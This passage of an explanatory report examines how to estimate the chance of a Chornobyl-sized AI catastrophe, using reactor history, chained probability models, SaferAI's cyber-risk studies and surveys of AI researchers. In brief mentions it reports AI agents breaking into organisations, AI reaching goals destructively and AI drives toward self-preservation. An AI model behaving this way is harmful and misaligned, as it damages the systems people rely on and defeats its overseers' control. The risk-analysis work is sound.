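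### What a calculation for Chornobyl would have missed

Soviet officials were more confident than the Americans. In 1983 Boris Semenov, a Soviet deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote in its *Bulletin* that a serious loss-of-coolant accident was practically impossible in an RBMK, the type of reactor at Chornobyl, because it had more than a thousand separate cooling circuits. That design does make one burst pipe less likely to drain the core. In February 1986 Vitali Sklyarov, Ukraine's energy minister, told the magazine *Soviet Life* that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years.

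Sklyarov didn't explain where his figure came from. If he meant 10,000 years of running a single reactor, the chance of a meltdown in the roughly 80 reactor-years that RBMKs had completed by that April was under 1%. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but it is more likely that the figure was wrong.

On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power fell too far, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel and held the reaction back. To compensate, the operators pulled out most of the control rods. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Later calculations put the number at eight, although the operators may not have known this, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*.

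In an RBMK, the reaction sped up when the cooling water turned to steam, and the faster reaction made more steam. Each control rod also had a graphite section beneath it that pushed water out of the bottom of the core as the rod went down, so inserting nearly all the rods at once briefly raised the power there. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the rods, the reactor exploded within seconds.

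An event tree drawn for this reactor in 1985 would have had a branch for "emergency shutdown fails", with a tiny probability based on records of stuck rods and broken motors, but probably no branch for the rods going in as designed and wrecking the reactor. According to an account in Nuclear Engineering International that takes the operators' side, nothing in the reactor's documentation mentioned this danger. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the rods at a new reactor in Lithuania in 1983, but the people who most needed this information didn't have it.

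The tree would also have treated linked failures as independent and multiplied their probabilities. Suppose an analyst gives a 1 in 100 chance each to the core becoming unstable, the operators running out of safety margin, and the shutdown system failing. If these are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. At Chornobyl they had a single cause, a core at low power with too few rods in it, so the right answer on those numbers would have been close to 1 in 100. The operators had also switched off some automatic protections to let the test go ahead, and statistics on how often a protection breaks down don't measure how often people disable it.

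According to another article in Nuclear Engineering International, the Soviet delegation told the IAEA in August 1986 that only flagrant breaches of the rules could have turned the design's drawbacks into a disaster. But the delegation's own report conceded design flaws, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. The IAEA's safety advisers also stressed the operators' actions at first. Their 1992 report, *The Chernobyl Accident*, often called INSAG-7, shifted the emphasis to the faulty control rods and safety systems, and also cited failures of regulation and management across the Soviet nuclear industry.

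The probability of such an accident depends on what caused it. If a reckless crew did, the risk was high for one night at one plant, but if the design did, the risk was present at every RBMK from the day it started running. The IAEA reported that between 1987 and 1991, engineers put 80 to 90 extra neutron absorbers into each reactor and roughly tripled the required margin, to the equivalent of 43 to 45 control rods. They would not have made these changes if the crew had been the only problem.

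### An invented chain for AI

The same arithmetic works for an AI catastrophe. The numbers in this example are made up to show how a chain behaves. Suppose people using AI, or AI agents acting alone, make ten serious attempts a year to break into systems that a whole economy depends on. They gain access in 5% of attempts. In 10% of those cases, the intrusion spreads before anyone can isolate it, and 5% of the intrusions that spread do $100 billion in damage.

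| Step | Separate barriers | Expected events a year | Shared weakness | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 10 a year | 10 | 10 a year | 10 |
| Attacker gains access | 5% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Intrusion escapes containment | 10% | 0.05 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Damage reaches $100 billion | 5% | 0.0025 | 5% | 0.0125 |

If the barriers fail independently, the yearly chance is 0.25%, or about 6% over the 24 years to the end of 2050. The right-hand columns assume that the weakness that lets an attacker in often defeats the containment too. If four in nine successful break-ins exploit such a weakness, and containment stops nine-tenths of the others, containment fails half the time (4/9 + 5/9 × 0.1 = 0.5). With the other inputs unchanged, the yearly chance rises to 1.25% and the chance by 2050 to 26%.

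Shared weaknesses are easy to imagine with AI. A company might use one copy of a model to write its software, a second to check the code and a third to watch the network for intruders. If the first copy leaves a flaw because it can't recognise that kind of flaw, the other two may well miss it too. Separate teams of people also share blind spots, but they aren't exact copies of one another.

The inputs are uncertain as well. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that each of the four factors is within a factor of three of the stated value. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out, and the uncertainty in the product is a factor of 3^√4 = 9. The yearly chance could then range from about 0.03% to 2.25%. But a forecaster who is too optimistic about one factor may be too optimistic about all of them for the same reason. If the errors always go in the same direction, the uncertainty is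 a factor of 3^4 = 81, and the range is about 0.003% to 20%.

Even with independent errors, the forecast for this year should be higher than 0.25%. That figure is the median, which the true chance is as likely to be above as below, and a forecast should be the mean. Somebody who thought the chance was either 2.25% or 0.03%, with even odds, should say about 1.1%, because the high possibility raises the average far more than the low one reduces it. If the errors follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a multiplicative scale), each factor has a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.67 in logarithms, and the product has twice that, 1.34. The mean is then e^(1.34²/2), or about 2.4, times the median, which is about 0.6% a year. Multiplying best guesses therefore tends to give too low a figure, unless the guesses are already means.

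The LEAP experts' forecast implies a 4% chance per year. Reaching that figure would take sixteen separate pathways, each as likely as the one in the left-hand columns. However, fifty deaths with little damage would also fulfil the forecast.

### Putting real numbers into the links

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has done the most detailed work of this kind for AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) estimated one link in such a chain, the chance that a criminal gang manages to create and deploy malware against a large American company. They started from a 25% chance without AI, a figure professional forecasters had supplied for another project. Then they showed security experts five puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven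 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI could solve.

The averages were 30% to 35% for the AI models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Seven people answered every question, and the researchers left out the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups, whose answers diverged. On the fourth puzzle, the final answers in one group ranged from 55% to 60%, while both people who answered in the other said 33%. The first group thought that many gangs have little technical skill, so a capable AI would help them a lot. The second thought that one can learn little about messy real operations from tidy puzzles. More puzzles wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because it was about what the test measured.

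In December, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled complete chains for nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to government espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, since the attacker must complete them all.

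The links form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor has a probability that depends on the factors with arrows leading to it. Unlike in a plain chain, where the numbers are fixed, an analyst can enter at the top how hard a task the AI can solve, and all the steps that depend on it change together. This accounts for one kind of shared cause. To get a result, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's stated ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time keeps an optimist's answers together, so their errors don't cancel out as they would if the computer mixed answers from different people.

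The researchers struggled to find enough experts. They approached 43, and nine agreed to work through one model, ransomware attacks on small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight models, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where both gave estimates, Claude's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened the gap, and the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in places more than ten times that based on Claude's.

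In seven of the nine cases, the models gave a higher risk with the AI of late 2025 than without it. Estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, where Claude reasoned that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Some of that fall was an artefact, because Claude tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removes the high values that pull up a mean. Estimated risk rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. Because AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations in 2026, that setting looks closer to the present than the one the researchers called state of the art.

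The output is the expected damage per year, which doesn't give the chance of a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe. An expected loss of $100 million could mean a thousand attacks that cost $100,000 each or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single $100 billion attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss, and that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, which their experts had to account for by intuition. They also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

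Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that precise probabilities make sense for AI risks. An engineer can break a power station down into components and look up how often each one fails, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also develop new ways to fail that its designers never considered. Assessors using their framework therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each spanning roughly an order of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

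Assessors work forwards from what a system can do and backwards from harms such as a failed power grid, in the hope that one search will find paths the other missed. They look for harm a model could cause by failing at its task, such as giving a water plant bad advice, and harm it could cause by succeeding, such as reaching its goal in a clever but destructive way. Fault trees were developed to analyse broken parts and are much better suited to the first kind. Broad ranges reflect the uncertainty in each step's probability better than decimals do, but they quickly become very wide when multiplied. If each of three steps could be anywhere within a factor of ten, the lowest and highest possible products are a factor of 1,000 apart.

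### Epidemics and insurers' scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much shorter chain in a 2025 study of AI and epidemics. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With the same AI capability, but with strong safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

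The experts had to imagine all the steps between a test score and an epidemic, so nobody can check those steps one by one. The score itself was easy to check, and tests showed that an OpenAI model had reached it by the spring of 2025, though most of the experts had expected that only after 2030. Taken at face value, their answers then imply an extra 1.2 percentage points of risk a year unless the safeguards are in place. That is a large increase for a disaster that would kill at least ten times as many people as the top of the Chornobyl-sized range. The study wouldn't count a Chornobyl-sized disaster, such as an accident with an engineered microbe that killed 200 people.

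Insurers need to know how much they could lose, so they start by choosing a disaster and then work out its cost in detail. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies described a hypothetical cyberattack that damages power stations in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without electricity, some for weeks. They estimated that it would cost the American economy $243 billion in the mildest version and over $1 trillion in the worst. In 2023 the same partners estimated that an attack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

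These two scenarios are close to the blackout and the week without a financial system that Geoffrey Hinton described, and they suggest that such events could cost more than $100 billion. The milder blackout would cost about 24 times as much as NotPetya, and the payments attack 350 times as much. But most of the cost is lost output, which economists estimate by modeling the economy with and without the attack. If people only postpone purchases until the payments system works again, the actual loss could be far smaller.

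The probabilities are vaguer than the costs. Lloyd's treated the blackout as improbable but within the range of one-in-200-year events that insurers must be able to survive. That standard comes from solvency rules, not from data on how often hackers shut down power grids. Neither scenario depends on AI. Both could help estimate the last step of an AI chain, from a successful attack to its cost, but estimates for the earlier steps would have to come from other sources.

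### Why the steps are worth more than the total

The main argument for these models is that people can check their assumptions one at a time. Someone who thinks the LEAP experts' 62% is too high can only offer a lower number, but someone who thinks the 0.25% in the invented chain is too high can argue that attackers gain access less than 5% of the time. A security company may have records that settle the question. The Reactor Safety Study was most useful in this way. Its core-melt figure was probably too low, but it directed attention to small leaks and operator error. By 1982 the head of the NRC was crediting the method with helping to set priorities for research and inspections.

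Comparisons between estimates are also more reliable than the estimates themselves. If the epidemic experts misjudged how many people want to start an epidemic, the 1.5% and the 0.4% would both be wrong by about the same factor, and the safeguards would still remove nearly three-quarters of the risk.

But a chain leaves out anything its builders didn't think of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the cyberattack models, explains that such networks normally include a "leak" term for unknown pathways. The researchers set theirs to zero for simplicity, and they also favoured kinds of attack that were common in the past. They defend this on the grounds that they were looking only twelve months ahead. That is reasonable, but the same approach would be a poor way to forecast to 2050. Even though General Electric's engineers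 knew how their reactors worked, they gave up in 1964 partly because they couldn't list all the paths to failure.

Many of the numbers are also borrowed from other forecasts or from tests of something else. The malware study bases its estimate on a figure of 25%, which was other forecasters' judgement. The researchers used puzzles about code to estimate an attacker's skill at deceiving employees, because they found no suitable test of that skill. A result like 1.25% looks like a measurement, which makes these substitutions hard to see. A very small result deserves even less trust, since the chance that the whole argument is wrong may be larger than the result itself.

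These faults don't all bias the total in the same direction, so it can't serve as an upper or lower limit. In the cyberattack models, missing pathways and neglected tails bias the figures downward. But the models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI and that defenders do nothing new in response, which biases the figures upward.

In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues suggest comparing a model's predictions with yearly losses. If a model predicts that AI will increase losses tenfold and the yearly totals don't change, something in the model is wrong. Ransomware hits companies every week, so this test could show within a few years whether the experts or Claude had the better estimate. It can't test estimates of how likely a serious break-in is to cause $100 billion in damage, because no break-in has ever caused that much.

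## Why judgements about rare disasters go wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula for adjusting an estimate to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Other errors arise when people put a number on a vague belief, or when those who agree to answer differ from those who don't. Most of the evidence about these errors comes from questions about human extinction, and some of the errors matter much less for a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe.

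### The chance that the argument is wrong

Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument behind an estimate is sound. The estimate is only P(X|A), the chance of the catastrophe if A is true. To get the overall chance, we have to add the cases in which the argument is unsound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a study estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

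A flaw rate of one in a thousand is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the best, and many wrong papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time when they give drugs, even though lives are at stake. The underlying model can also be wrong, even if the arithmetic is right. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

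Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take such studies at face value, the best estimate in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the study's figure.

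### Two particle colliders

One test case is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, physicists considered whether it could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Arnon Dar and colleagues used this evidence to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

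Their argument takes about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the calculated risk. The collider's safety case relied on reasoning from cosmic rays that did turn out to be flawed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters destroyed most planets, every observer would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was probably safe all along.

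A disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to count it, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that it is rare. But people survive disasters like Chornobyl, so the years without an AI catastrophe of that size are evidence about its rate, even if there are few of them.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how physicists had described their results. Dar's upper limit on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth was 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years. With six billion people alive, that is 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought the collider would clearly never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Dar's group also wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but their limit of 2 in a billion per year would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Another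 group said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it.

These figures are all upper limits. They show how large the risk could be without contradicting what astronomers see, and Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero. The 4% a year that the rule of three gave for AI is the same kind of limit, so it would be just as wrong to quote it as the chance of a catastrophe.

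The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva had a stronger safety case. Two physicists offered three arguments that black holes would not be a danger, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. Extra arguments help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Ord and colleagues still wanted more work. If society should accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be confident that it was.

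A one-in-a-million chance of disaster matters only when a very large number of lives are at stake. If the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, that chance amounts to 6,500 expected deaths, but if it would kill 5,000, the figure is 0.005. For a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe, the difference between one in a million and one in a billion is therefore unimportant, because either chance would be low enough to ignore.

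### Correcting an estimate of several percent

Real estimates for a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe are far higher. Ord and colleagues say the correction might change a moderately high estimate only from 10% to 10.001%. That assumes the argument behind the estimate is very probably sound, and no one should assume this about a forecast of AI accidents.

The invented chain in the last section gave a yearly chance of 0.25% if the barriers were independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chain leaves out something important, and that the yearly chance is 2% if it does. The corrected figure is 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.6%. That is more than double the original, but far less than the thousandfold increase in the first example.

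For larger probabilities, correcting for possible errors in reasoning can raise or lower the estimate. The LEAP experts put the chance of their smaller event by 2050 at 62%. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the experts' reasoning is unsound, and who would otherwise say 20%, should arrive at 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 20%, or 49%. If they would otherwise say 90%, the result is 70%. A critic who thinks the panel's method is poor therefore also has to say what probability they would give without it, which might not be low for an event that requires only fifty deaths.

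### One question in several wordings

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results of the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Each researcher who answered about extinction got one of three questions on the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The next survey, from December 2024, did not come out until September 2026.

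| Year of survey | Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2024 | future AI advances | 10% | 18.3% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet researchers asked only about loss of control gave higher probabilities than those asked the general question. Each researcher saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a particular cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Limiting the question to the next 100 years made little difference, perhaps because many researchers expected the danger to come within a century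 anyway.

The means are much higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. IFLScience called the 5% median a mean, but the mean was three times as high.

The medians also exaggerate the difference between wordings. People like round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share who say at least 10% passes one half. In 2023 that share ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three questions. When researchers instead divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 38% of them gave the worst outcome at least 10%, according to the journal version of the survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

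The same jump probably explains most of the change between 2023 and 2024. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the new results, reports that 51% of respondents across the three wordings gave at least 10%, just enough to raise the median to that level. The rest of the change may be real, or may be because different people answered.

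Wording had an even larger effect on when researchers expected very capable AI. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead when machines could automate every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys.

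Asking people for a probability also makes them consider a risk they might not have raised themselves. Portfolio notes that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when the question was open. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the probability of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation this year. Questions about a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe could produce the same odd result, with "an AI error that brings down a power grid" getting a higher probability than the broader "an AI-driven event".

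### Odds instead of percentages

Switching from percentages to odds changed people's answers far more than any of these rewordings did. The experiment accompanied the 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. For comparison, the Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

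In a follow-up survey, the Institute first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the probability of each disaster in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, a 600,000-fold drop in the AI estimate.

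The Institute introduced the 1-in-X format and the examples together, so the result doesn't show which had more effect. A cleaner test would show some people the lightning and president examples as percentages, and others everyday examples, such as rolling a five, in the 1-in-X format. The lower answer also isn't obviously better. It implies that extinction from AI by 2100 is a third as likely as a given baby becoming president, and it seems doubtful that many of those people would have stood by that.

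The tournament's experts had put AI-caused extinction at 3% and its superforecasters at 0.38%, but neither group took part in the odds experiment. They are more used to probabilities and many had settled views, so the new format would probably have changed their answers less than the public's. However, the public's answers changed so much that a far smaller effect would still matter. A shift by a factor of 100 would turn the experts' 3% into 0.03%.

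Asking for odds in the form "1 in ___" can change forecasts of a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe much less than forecasts of extinction. Odds of 62% are about 1 in 1.6, and somebody who thinks an event more likely than not has no reason to write "1 in a million" in the blank. People can also compare fifty deaths with plane crashes and blackouts they remember, while they have no such comparison for extinction. Still, a blank after "1 in" suggests a large number, so the public's 35% in the LEAP survey might well have been lower in that format.

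### Round numbers, anchors and neglected thresholds

People who think a disaster is possible but extremely unlikely often write 1%, because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. If they believe the chance is 1 in 10,000, rounding up multiplies their estimate by 100. Others write 5% to mean roughly the same thing. If 95 out of 100 people round a tiny probability up to 1% and the other five write zero, the mean is 0.95%, which contains almost no information about what any of them believe.

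Rounding can badly distort forecasts of a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe if the question is about a single year, although rounding 62% to 60% does no harm. The invented chain gave 0.25% a year, or about 6% by the end of 2050. A forecaster who rounded the yearly figure up to 1% would imply a 21% chance by 2050. If asked about 2050 instead, the same forecaster might have rounded 6% to 5%. It is therefore safer to ask about a long period and calculate the yearly rate from the answer.

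Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In the odds experiment, the figures for lightning and the president could have acted as anchors, and a scale from 0% to 100% may act as one too.

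Published estimates can also become anchors. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The figure in the title matches the median of the 2024 survey, but the models learned from text that constantly quotes such figures, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Anchoring also affects forecasts of smaller disasters. A panel that first sees a list of air crashes will probably give a higher figure than a panel told that no AI accident has been as large as Chornobyl.

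Ignoring the size of the threshold probably distorts forecasts of a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe more than any of these other errors. William Desvousges and colleagues showed the general effect in the early 1990s, when they asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to have pictured a bird covered in oil and priced that. Similarly, somebody who hears "AI catastrophe" may picture a blackout or a crash and estimate the chance of that, whatever number of deaths the question specifies.

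Researchers could test whether forecasters take the death threshold into account by giving different thresholds to different groups. If deaths from disasters follow a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, events that kill at least 5,000 people should be a hundredth as frequent as events that kill at least fifty. The LEAP experts' answers imply a rate of 0.04 a year for the lower threshold, so the rate for the higher one should be about 0.0004 a year, or a 1% chance by 2050. If a group asked about the higher threshold answered 40%, its members would almost certainly be ignoring the threshold.

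The Metaculus users and the LEAP experts did give much lower probabilities for larger disasters. However, the LEAP experts were asked about both smaller and larger disasters, which would have reminded them that the larger ones need a lower number. People asked about only one size don't get that reminder.

### Who answers

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 audience members before and after the talk. They adapted the AI Impacts question and asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023.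 Afterwards it was between 60% and 80%.

A free evening talk with that title attracts people who already take the idea seriously. Before the talk, 93% of these 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. The "unimpeded" clause probably pushed estimates up too, since it excludes futures in which governments step in.

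The answer format also distorted the results. People chose from seven bands, the lowest of which was "under 5%", and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its band. If everyone in the room had thought the chance was one in a million, the survey would have produced an average of 2.5%. The reported median of 70% after the event is also the midpoint of a band, since nobody could enter an exact figure. Only 35 of the 89 people changed their answer, 29 of them upwards. Those who had heard little about the subject before were the most likely to change their answer, and none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate.

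Interviews with employees of AI labs have the same weakness. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with twelve current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff were over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

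Such personal estimates also often cover different periods or assume different conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so an average of the three would be meaningless.

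Selection bias can affect large surveys too. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading venues, and about 10% responded. Their mean answer to the general question was 18.3%. If the other 90% would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be 0.1 × 18.3% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 6%. Nobody knows what they would have said, and they could equally have been more worried than those who responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. People who expect AI to advance a long way may also be keener to answer, and they can still fear that progress.

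In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences. The 111 respondents, again about 10% of those invited, were mostly academics. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw future AI as a controllable tool that we can always switch off. People in the other saw it as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and worried much more about catastrophe.

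The survey measured agreement with statements, which is a poor substitute for a probability estimate. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both statements, and they could have had in mind a 0.1% or a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. Most of the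 safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, which would strengthen any link between knowledge and concern. Respondents' views hardly changed after they read a short passage about AI risk, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

The disagreement between the two clusters matters more for extinction than for a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe. An AI system without drives of its own can still give a power station's operators bad advice, and a tool that we can switch off may do the damage before anyone switches it off. If a panel is full of people who fear extinction, its estimates for an accident that kills fifty people aren't necessarily biased to the same degree, or even in the same direction, as its estimates for extinction.

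## Combining forecasts and checking forecasters

The rule used to combine a panel's answers into one number can change the result severalfold. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 17.2%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.0457, which converts back to a probability of 0.0457/1.0457, or 4.4%.

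| Rule | The five answers | If the highest rises to 90% | If the lowest falls to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 17.2% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 6.1% | 1.1% |

### What each rule assumes

The mean is the right rule if one of the five people understands the situation and nobody knows which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so the chance of the catastrophe is the average of their answers. But one high answer can dominate the mean. Here the 60% answer contributes 12 of the 17.2 percentage points.

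The median is a reasonable way to combine forecasts as long as people are as likely to guess too high as too low. It ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which helps if the people who gave them were careless but loses information if someone who said 60%, for example, had good evidence.

The geometric mean of odds works well when forecasters are all estimating the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If news should double everyone's odds, the combined odds double too, which isn't true of the mean. The method uses odds because percentages give inconsistent results. The geometric mean of the five percentages is 3.6%, and that of the five chances of *no* catastrophe is 78.6%, which leaves 18% unaccounted for. But the method gives a lot of weight to tiny answers, and a single zero makes the result zero regardless of the other answers.

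The Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts mostly report medians, while the Delphi study of 272 experts used means. The choice of method matters less when the answers are near the middle of the scale, as many forecasts of a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe by 2050 probably are. For example, answers of 30%, 50%, 62%, 75% and 85% have a mean of 60%, while the median and the geometric mean of odds both give 62%.

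None of these rules can produce a figure above the highest individual forecast, although the correct figure is sometimes higher. Suppose a disaster has a base rate of 1%, and each of five people has an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each of them would say about 2%, but someone with all five pieces would multiply the odds by 32 and say 24%. This is probably a small problem for forecasts about AI, because the forecasters mostly read the same news and arguments.

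### The Samotsvety estimates

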